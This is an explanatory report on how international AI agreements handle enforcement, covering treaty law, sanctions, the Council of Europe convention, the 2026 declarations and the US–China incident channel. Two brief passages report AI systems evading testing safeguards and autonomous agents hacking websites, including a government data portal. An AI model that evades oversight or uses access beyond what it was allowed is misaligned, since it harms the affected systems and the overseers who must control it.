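# Enforcement Mechanisms Specified in International AI Agreements Before Signature

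## What does it mean to settle enforcement before an agreement is signed?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments between states about how they, and the companies on their territory, will build or use AI systems. Some are treaties, written agreements that bind their parties under international law. Others are declarations, pledges or resolutions that are not legally binding. A state may break either kind of agreement, and enforcement is how other states respond, by penalizing the offender or physically stopping the breach.

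Enforcement is pre-committed when negotiators write into the text, before anyone signs, who decides that a breach has happened, what follows, or who supplies the means to enforce the agreement. They can also leave those matters until a breach occurs. Signature is the dividing line because it usually closes the text. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), signature makes the text definitive unless the negotiators have chosen another procedure. After that, no state can change the text alone, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. Before signature, a government that wants a penalty clause can make it a condition of joining. Afterwards, the government needs the other parties to agree, and one of them may be the state it wants to deter.

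### From first draft to first breach

Suppose twelve states, including the United States and China, want a treaty to stop anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total used in a training run is a rough measure of its size. The treaty would resemble real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and divides such agreements into rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical measures such as chip tracking and inspections.

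The twelve states first negotiate and adopt a text. Adoption requires all of them to consent, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states voting are enough unless they set a different rule. At a conference, a state can therefore be outvoted on an enforcement clause, but it cannot be forced to join the agreement.

States then sign the treaty, but because it requires ratification, signing does not yet bind them to the limit. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention does impose a smaller duty on signatories, which must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until they make clear that they will not join. A signatory that rushed through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the meantime would probably breach that duty.

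A state accepts a treaty as binding by ratifying it. Before ratifying, governments have time to win approval at home and pass the laws they need, which here might include one requiring companies to report large training runs. The treaty enters into force, or begins to apply, on whatever terms the negotiators chose. These terms often require a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes ratification by named states or a waiting period. The imagined treaty would surely have to name both the United States and China, since neither would want to stop alone. The states can also agree to apply some provisions provisionally before the treaty enters into force.

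Two years later, inspectors discover that one party, State X, has trained a model above the limit in a data centre it never declared. If the agreement has no provisions on breaches, the other eleven have to agree on whether this was a violation, who may rule on it and what to do, while State X argues its case and keeps its model. If the agreement names a body, a deadline and a set of penalties, they can go straight to a decision, though they may still fail to reach one.

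### Verification, enforcement and compliance

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its obligations. In the imagined treaty, inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips, install cameras and check the owner's records against what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart (2024) worked out such methods in detail in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and deliberately left enforcement aside.

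Enforcement would mean the other parties halting chip sales to State X, or inspectors cutting power to the offending site. The same facility can be used for both monitoring and enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten describe monitored facilities where hardware stays off if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing, and where the last resort is to shut down the whole site.

Compliance is conduct that matches the obligation, whatever the reason. A state with too few chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP complies without trying, and so does a state whose companies never planned such a run. A record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that the penalties work.

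The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states, but it has no power to enforce on its own authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts similar constraints for any "IAEA for AI". An agreement that only copied the IAEA would therefore provide for inspections without settling what happens after inspectors find a violation.

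In a 1961 article, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that "detecting violations is not enough", as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The important question is whether the violator ends up better off, and a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction will not fear discovery.

### The range of responses

Public censure is the mildest response. In April 2021, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) condemned Syria in a decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), that listed three attacks from March 2017 with the approximate hour, the type of aircraft and the minimum number of people affected. Censure is easy for the accusers, but Iklé doubted that it hurt violators much, because people around the world soon forget.

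A harsher measure takes away votes or benefits. Under Article 19 of the United Nations Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The 2021 decision on Syria also suspended that country's rights to vote in the OPCW, stand for its Executive Council and hold office. This was the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997, according to Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that the OPCW restored those rights in July 2026, citing the change in circumstances since the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. Under an AI treaty, a member might lose access to shared safety research.

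The injured states can also stop keeping their own side of the bargain, a form of self-help. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention contains the default rules. It covers only a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may invoke the breach to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. With more parties there are three possibilities:

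- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender alone or for everybody.
- A party that the breach specially affects may invoke it to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may invoke it to suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the rest.

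A limit on AI training seems to fit the last description, since each state's restraint makes sense only while its rivals hold back too. But suspending a treaty is slow. A state must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one any party may begin conciliation. Article 60 doesn't override the treaty's own provisions on breach, so negotiators can write a faster procedure.

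Suspension would also let the other eleven states respond to one forbidden training run with more of them, which is the outcome they signed the treaty to prevent. Iklé saw the same weakness in any response that merely restores the situation before the agreement. He summed it up as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since the cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does.

Trade and financial sanctions can leave the offender worse off than it was before the treaty. The OPCW (2023) reported that in November 2023 its members recommended collective measures of this kind for the first time, with each member acting under its own national law to keep certain chemical precursors, manufacturing equipment and related technology from reaching Syria. Such measures are potent against AI developers because a few firms control much of their supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note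 that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Financial pressure can work even without a treaty. Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, cite the Financial Action Task Force, which issues non-binding standards against money laundering. Blacklisting pushed countries to raise their standards so that they could keep dealing with foreign banks.

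Parties may instead refer the breach to the UN Security Council. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic and diplomatic sanctions, which every UN member has agreed to carry out. Sanctions need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United Nations Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member such as the United States or China can veto sanctions against itself.

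Force authorised by the Council comes last. Article 42 of the Charter permits action by air, sea or land, including blockade, if the Council considers that other measures would be, or have proved, inadequate. Whether an AI treaty should promise such action in advance is among the most disputed questions in the field.

One proposed response falls outside this scale. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes schemes in which the signatories jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would stop a breach without a vote or an army. Finke hopes for such hardware but plans for the states not having it.

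### Five degrees of advance commitment

Negotiators can settle much or little of this before signature. The table lists the options from least to most settled, with the clause each would add to the imagined treaty.

| Degree | What the text fixes in advance | Clause in the imagined treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | None |
| Duty to consult | That the parties will talk | The parties meet within 30 days of a complaint |
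| Body with open powers | Who will deal with breaches | A commission begins work at once; a later conference decides what it may impose |
| Listed penalties | Who decides, by what steps, and from which penalties | The commission rules within 30 days; a two-thirds vote suspends voting rights, then chip sales |
| Pledged resources | The money, equipment or forces behind the response | Each party pays into an enforcement fund and keeps named units on call |

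Many treaties contain no formal punishment provisions. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examines a random sample of treaties registered with the UN. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements in the sample contained such provisions, but the share was much lower among security and environmental agreements. An agreement limiting AI training most resembles the security agreements. Koremenos (2011) points out that a treaty may not need a given provision, or that other features of its design may serve the same purpose. Some human rights treaties without enforcement mechanisms still prompt enforcement outside the treaty.

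In 1972, the first strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission. As Roberts notes, the two sides were to discuss questions of compliance there, but neither gave the commission power to punish the other.

Finke's proposal for ending a limit on AI is a close parallel to a body with open powers. It recommends founding a new organisation at the start and letting it specify, after a fixed period, the conditions for relaxing the limit. Negotiators could treat penalties the same way. They would sign sooner but argue about penalties later, perhaps with a party that by then had something to hide.

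The model for listed penalties is Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. The Executive Council first asks the state to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the conference of all the parties may restrict or suspend its rights. If a prohibited activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The repeated "may" means that the parties agreed on the possible penalties and the procedure for reaching them, but remained free to use none.

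Pledging resources is the rarest and most ambitious degree of settling enforcement before signature. In Article 43 of the United Nations Charter, all members pledged to make armed forces available to the Security Council, but left the numbers, types and readiness of those forces to special agreements to be made after signing. According to the UN Security Council's *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, a record of the Council's practice, states never concluded those agreements.

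Treaties can fall between these categories. For example, a clause that only refers breaches to the Security Council settles who will decide but leaves the penalty open, so it commits the parties to less than the chemical weapons model does.

### Why the question is pressing for AI

Some agreements hardly need punishment. Koremenos observes that once states have settled on a common technical standard, none of them gains by abandoning it. A limit on AI training is different, because a state that secretly exceeds it while others comply may pull ahead in a technology of great economic and military value. Scher and Thiergart expect some governments to see a strategic benefit in cheating and design their inspections against well-resourced states. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), countries would be "not trusting each other to self-enforce an agreement". Iklé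 argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Censure and the loss of a vote would weigh very little against a lead in advanced AI.

Time is the other difficulty. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four. The chemical weapons procedure was slower. OPCW investigators attributed the March 2017 attacks to Syria in April 2020. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to respond in July 2020, and the suspension followed in April 2021. Even counted from the investigators' finding, the penalty took just over a year, although the treaty had set out the steps in advance. Under the same procedure, a country that breached an AI treaty might be penalised only after it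 had already used its advantage.

Enforcement may also start late because violations may be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power, more of the relevant sites will be too small to detect reliably. Epoch AI, a research group, has identified facilities that house just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

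These are reasons to prepare a response early, but a prepared response might still fail. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that enforcement falters during geopolitical tension, even where capable inspectorates exist, and that AI develops faster than diplomacy, so penalties may be out of date by the time anyone needs them. Finke expects that, without shared control of the hardware, great powers would face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. The value of those reputations would then depend on whether countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

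## What enforcement do today's international AI agreements contain?

Governments have endorsed five prominent international texts on AI since 2023, and none of them contains a penalty for breaking it. Only the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty, and the other four are non-binding. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. Three more followed in 2026: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, and the Bridgetown Call to Action, from a UN summit in Barbados, on 23 November. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

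On the scale that runs from silence to pledged resources, the treaty reaches a duty to consult, and the declarations stay at silence.

| Text | Legal form | Main undertakings | Monitoring | If a party breaks it | Money or forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Declaration | Identify shared risks, support research, meet again | None | Nothing stated | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of the parties; independent bodies at home | Negotiation or other peaceful settlement | Running costs of the conference |
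| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Statement by political leaders | Test models before release, coordinate standards, explore a UN institution | Shared incident reports; verification, if the institution comes about | Nothing stated | None |
| Paris Call | Declaration by governments and companies | Evaluate models in a common way, build shutdown mechanisms, protect whistleblowers | Published test results, incident reports, some outside evaluation | Nothing beyond national law | None |
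| Bridgetown Call to Action | Political appeal | Invest in AI capacity in poorer countries | Left to a future framework | Nothing stated | None; a proposed fund seeks $3 billion |

Most of these texts could hardly include a penalty even if the signatories wanted one, because they lack rules precise enough to break. None limits how much computing power a developer may use, so the forbidden training run by the hypothetical State X would not breach any of them.

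### A treaty without penalties

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. By mid-2025, no signatory had ratified it.

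Parties to the convention undertake to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duty is strictest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party declares on joining whether it will apply the convention's principles or address the risks through other suitable measures. Parties must also provide remedies for people whose human rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

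Each government reports on its measures to the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all member governments, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and hold public hearings. Every party also needs at least one independent domestic body with the powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance. No foreign inspector checks any of this, so the other parties depend on what a government chooses to report and on what journalists or campaigners find out.

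Article 29 requires parties that disagree about how the convention applies to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the conference. The article sets no deadline and gives no court jurisdiction, so a government can easily stall. The conference has one sanction, which is that it may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, as the Council expelled Russia in 2022. But that sanction depends on a state's general record, so a party could neglect the AI convention for years without triggering it.

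Self-help also offers little, because a government that stopped protecting its people from abusive AI in response to a neighbour doing the same would mostly harm its own people.

The Council of Europe's members already have a stronger enforcement mechanism in the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a court issues judgments that bind governments. People in member states can still bring a complaint about AI to that court if it involves a right that treaty protects. Some abuses may therefore be subject to enforcement from outside the AI convention, as Koremenos observed of other human rights treaties.

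The convention's exemptions matter more for frontier AI than its lack of penalties, because penalties could not apply to exempt activities. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although they are still expected to respect international law and their own democratic processes. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret military training run would be exempt as both defence and research, and an ordinary commercial one would usually be exempt until the developer released the model.

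### What the September call asks of the United Nations

Of the four non-binding texts, the Bletchley Declaration has the widest support among the great powers, with endorsements from both the United States and China. The signatories agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and meet again, and they accepted that national approaches might differ. They also said that developers of frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. It is hard to imagine a government being found in breach of these commitments, which probably helps explain why so many could sign.

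The 2026 texts were written at a time of greater anxiety about AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the call with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission.

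The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

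That institution would set standards, giving evaluators in different countries a common measure of what counts as safe. It would also "enable verification", which could mean anything from training inspectors to conducting inspections. And it would convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model might become useful for a serious cyberattack.

The last function is the closest to enforcement, but it provides only for a meeting of states. The leaders named no thresholds and no one to judge whether a model had crossed one. They did not settle whether the institution could convene the meeting itself or only at a member's request, or what the states could do once they met. Their call does not cover penalties or who would pay the institution's staff. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, the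 call is not binding and creates no agency or global testing regime, so governments would have to negotiate all of that. "Mandatory" testing would also depend on later action, because only national or regional law can oblige a company to test its models.

Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison makes the call look stronger than it is. The IAEA's members fund a standing corps of inspectors, and its statute requires its board to report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council. The September text has no equivalent of either. However, Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953 and the IAEA was founded only in 1957, so an outline this thin can still grow into an institution with a budget and a procedure.

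An institution that referred breaches to the Security Council would need different backers. None of the Council's five permanent members was among the launch signatories, so breaches would go to states that had not endorsed the institution's creation, any one of which could veto the response.

### Paris and the reliance on national law

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, persuaded AI developers to sign alongside governments. Counts of the signatories vary because the text stayed open to new signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Both lists include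 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Neither includes China or the United States, although ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting.

Some of the promises are specific enough that an outsider could notice if they were broken. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff use it. The shutdown commitment goes further than the Council of Europe convention, which mostly does not cover unreleased models.

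But the Paris Call lets a company build the means to stop and then decide for itself whether to use them, whereas the keys Finke describes are held jointly.

Other promises are so qualified that a company or government could do very little and still claim to have kept them. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

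The firmest language commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This leaves enforcement to national law, which varies a good deal. The EU's AI Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In a country that has set no standards, a developer has none to comply with. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

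Liability could become a second means of enforcement. The policy makers who signed recognise that the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm. If they enact such rules, victims of an AI accident could sue the developer without waiting for their government to act. But lawsuits compensate people after the harm, and would do little against a state that trained a dangerous model in secret.

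The official copies differ in one word. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas where the signatories want urgent results, but the Canadian text omits it. The difference matters little because no later paragraph sets up a way for states to verify one another's conduct.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the Paris Call for lacking means of enforcement. Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions regime in the French presidency's communiqué. The criticism is fair, but it would apply more strongly to the earlier declarations, because the Paris signatories at least made a few commitments that a later agreement could back with penalties.

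### Bridgetown and a framework within a year

At the close of the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risk within the next year, backed by independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. According to the UN's account, carried by allAfrica (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot implement these alone.

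This kind of oversight is verification, and Guterres did not propose a penalty for a country or company that failed an evaluation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wants compatible national approaches rather than one uniform system. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains that the summit's organisers hoped to identify common principles that states could adapt, and did not aim for a treaty or binding rules.

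Guterres's deadline is short by diplomatic standards. Just before the summit, states meeting in Geneva extended their talks on autonomous weapons until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press for the framework. He has said he will recommend that his successor pay close attention to controlling AI.

The Bridgetown declaration mostly concerns funding but commits no money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with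 initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the declaration.

Spending on capacity may do more for enforcement than it seems to, because a country that cannot test a model cannot tell whether the developer has broken a safety standard. According to UN figures reported by Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If oversight began tomorrow, most of the evidence about breaches would come from a small group of rich states, and the accused might dismiss it as partisan.

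Two speakers at Bridgetown went further than any of the texts. Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed with an interviewer that a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

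Both ideas use buying power in place of a treaty body, as the money-laundering blacklists do. They would work best for a large market, because a developer could easily give up customers in Barbados but would struggle to give up those in the whole EU. Neither would affect a model that a government trained for its own use and never sold, which is the case that most worries people who want a limit on training.

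### Washington, Beijing and the incident channel

The United States opposes the kind of institution that the September call and the Bridgetown appeal point towards. At the UN in September 2026, American officials rejected central international control of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had done before the Security Council a year earlier. Donald Trump repeated this position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, he said that his country opposes any globalist regulation that might control or restrain AI and would not allow such regulation. He conceded that AI has some bad elements, which need careful management.

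At home his administration has preferred promises from companies. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a pledge by AI firms, labeled "morally binding", that states no penalty. Mediafax describes the outcome as a voluntary code of conduct on safety. Sixteen developers had made a more exact pledge, the Frontier Safety Commitments, around the Seoul summit of May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves, but the pledge gave no one outside the company the power to enforce this.

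China has been friendlier to international institutions. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China has still not accepted outside inspection or penalties. It did not join the September call at its launch, and it is not on the published lists for Paris. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either Washington or Beijing had committed to the Bridgetown appeal.

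The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN, though on a narrower matter. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The summit did produce plans for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both official statements, which differ slightly. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council used "AI" and promised the exchange in November.

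On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the US–China AI incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command.

The channel is meant for accidents and misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote after OpenAI admitted that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche argued that if such agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. A hotline would help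 in that situation, but not much against a government that had decided to cheat, which would simply deny the charge.

Even the basic terms were undecided before the Shenzhen meeting. Stephen Wu, an investor the newspaper quotes, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

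Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff reports that he also said AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The principle would be very hard to verify, because satellites and chip counters could detect little about a commander's part in a decision. Bessent announced it in a television interview and described no means of checking it.

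The strongest means of pressure in the US-China relationship, American export controls on advanced AI chips, is not part of any agreement. In the same interview Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of these chips to China. Washington uses the controls in its own interest and without a finding that China has broken a promise, so Beijing cannot get them lifted through good conduct. If the two governments wrote the controls into a treaty, easing them for compliance and restoring them after a breach, they would have a substantial penalty. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the disputes still open between the two countries, and reports that the two leaders are expected to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

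## How does a binding treaty differ from a non-binding resolution in securing compliance?

A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, which gives the other parties legal rights against it. Ignoring a non-binding resolution breaks only a political commitment, though other states may still protest or stop cooperating. The difference is smaller in practice, because international law has no police force and many treaties create rights that nobody can use.

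### What legal force adds

Any state may take unfriendly but lawful steps against another, such as ending aid or expelling diplomats, even if the other state has broken no law. This is called retorsion. If a state breaks a binding obligation, the injured states may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal. For example, if State X trained a model above the treaty limit, another party could suspend an unrelated aviation agreement with it or freeze its government's assets. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions for countermeasures. The injured state must first call on the offender to comply, keep its response proportionate and stop once the offender complies. It may not use force.

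When a state breaches a binding treaty, the states it injures may take countermeasures, such as suspending obligations they owe it. For AI, this extra freedom may be worth little to the strongest states. Cutting off advanced chips would probably hurt a violator most, and the United States already restricts their sale to China, relying on security exceptions in trade law. Countermeasures would matter more to states that make no chips and would have to suspend some other obligation instead.

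A court can also rule on whether a state has breached a treaty, but only if the states concerned have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case if both sides agree, if the treaty sends disputes there, or if both have filed general declarations accepting its jurisdiction. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause sending disputes to the court, which the United States or China could refuse. A judgment may also go unenforced. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

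Ratification can also change domestic law, though the effect varies by country. Dutch courts can apply suitable treaty provisions directly, even against a conflicting statute. In the United Kingdom, a treaty creates no rights or duties in domestic courts until Parliament legislates. In the United States, whether courts can apply a treaty without legislation depends on the treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an ICJ judgment did not bind state courts unless Congress had legislated.

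A treaty's most useful effect on frontier AI may be to make governments regulate private companies, which do most of the training. If each party had to license large training runs, national regulators and prosecutors would enforce the requirement, and a company that broke it would answer to its own country's courts. But a government that wants to cheat can exempt its own projects or tell prosecutors not to bring cases.

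Leaving a treaty is a public act. If the text has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that parties may not leave unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then they must give twelve months' notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events that justify it. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a non-binding political commitment, on a president's announcement. Three months' notice in an AI treaty would help against a state that still had to build its data centres, but would do little against one that already had the chips and could start training on the day the notice expired.

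### Binding is not the same as enforceable

A rule is binding if the law obliges a state to follow it. It is enforceable if someone can penalize the state for not following it. Some international agreements are only binding, some are only enforceable, some are both, and some are neither.

| | Somebody can impose a cost | Nobody has the job of imposing a cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | European Union treaties | Reporting duty in the Arms Trade Treaty |
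| **Non-binding** | Money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force | Bletchley Declaration |

EU law is unusually enforceable. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a member state that ignores its judgments. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus 1 million for each further day of noncompliance, for failing to obey an earlier ruling on asylum. The European Commission could collect the money by deducting it from Hungary's EU funds.

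The Arms Trade Treaty is just as binding, and it requires each party to report its arms imports and exports by 31 May every year, but it sets no penalty for failing to report. As of 27 August 2026, 61 per cent of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 had delivered one (Nijs 2026, *Status of Reporting*).

The non-binding standards against money laundering, backed by a blacklist, probably change more behaviour than this legal duty does. The Bletchley Declaration has neither legal force nor a blacklist. The Council of Europe's AI convention will belong with the Arms Trade Treaty in the top right of the table once it enters into force. By March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed the convention, but it had not entered into force (*What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026).

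### Resolutions that bind

Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost anything, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. Its binding powers concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. It can also set up new bodies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025 established an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Assembly did not need a treaty to do this, but it could not have ordered a government to let the panel's scientists into a data centre.

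A UN General Assembly resolution can still be the first step towards law. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a resolution in 1948, and it took states until 1966 to adopt two binding covenants based on it.

The Security Council can bind all UN members, because in Article 25 of the Charter they agree to carry out its decisions. According to a UN record of practice, only four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 explicitly invoked that article, three of them to stress Iraq's obligations. Whether a given paragraph is binding therefore depends largely on its wording, especially on whether the Council "decides" something or merely "calls upon" states to do it.

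Both verbs appear in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), the closest thing to a treaty made by resolution. The Council was worried that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace, and decided that all states "shall" do three things:

- give no support to non-state actors that seek such weapons;
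- adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them;
- control related materials, through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licences with criminal or civil penalties.

In later paragraphs the Council only "calls upon" states to promote the existing treaties and cooperate against trafficking. It also created a committee to examine their reports and asked for the first reports within six months.

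The resolution's main advantage was speed. A Chatham House briefing, *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), observed that the Security Council had bound every UN member faster than a treaty usually could. It added that the resolution did not authorise force, and that its success would depend on whether the committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide.

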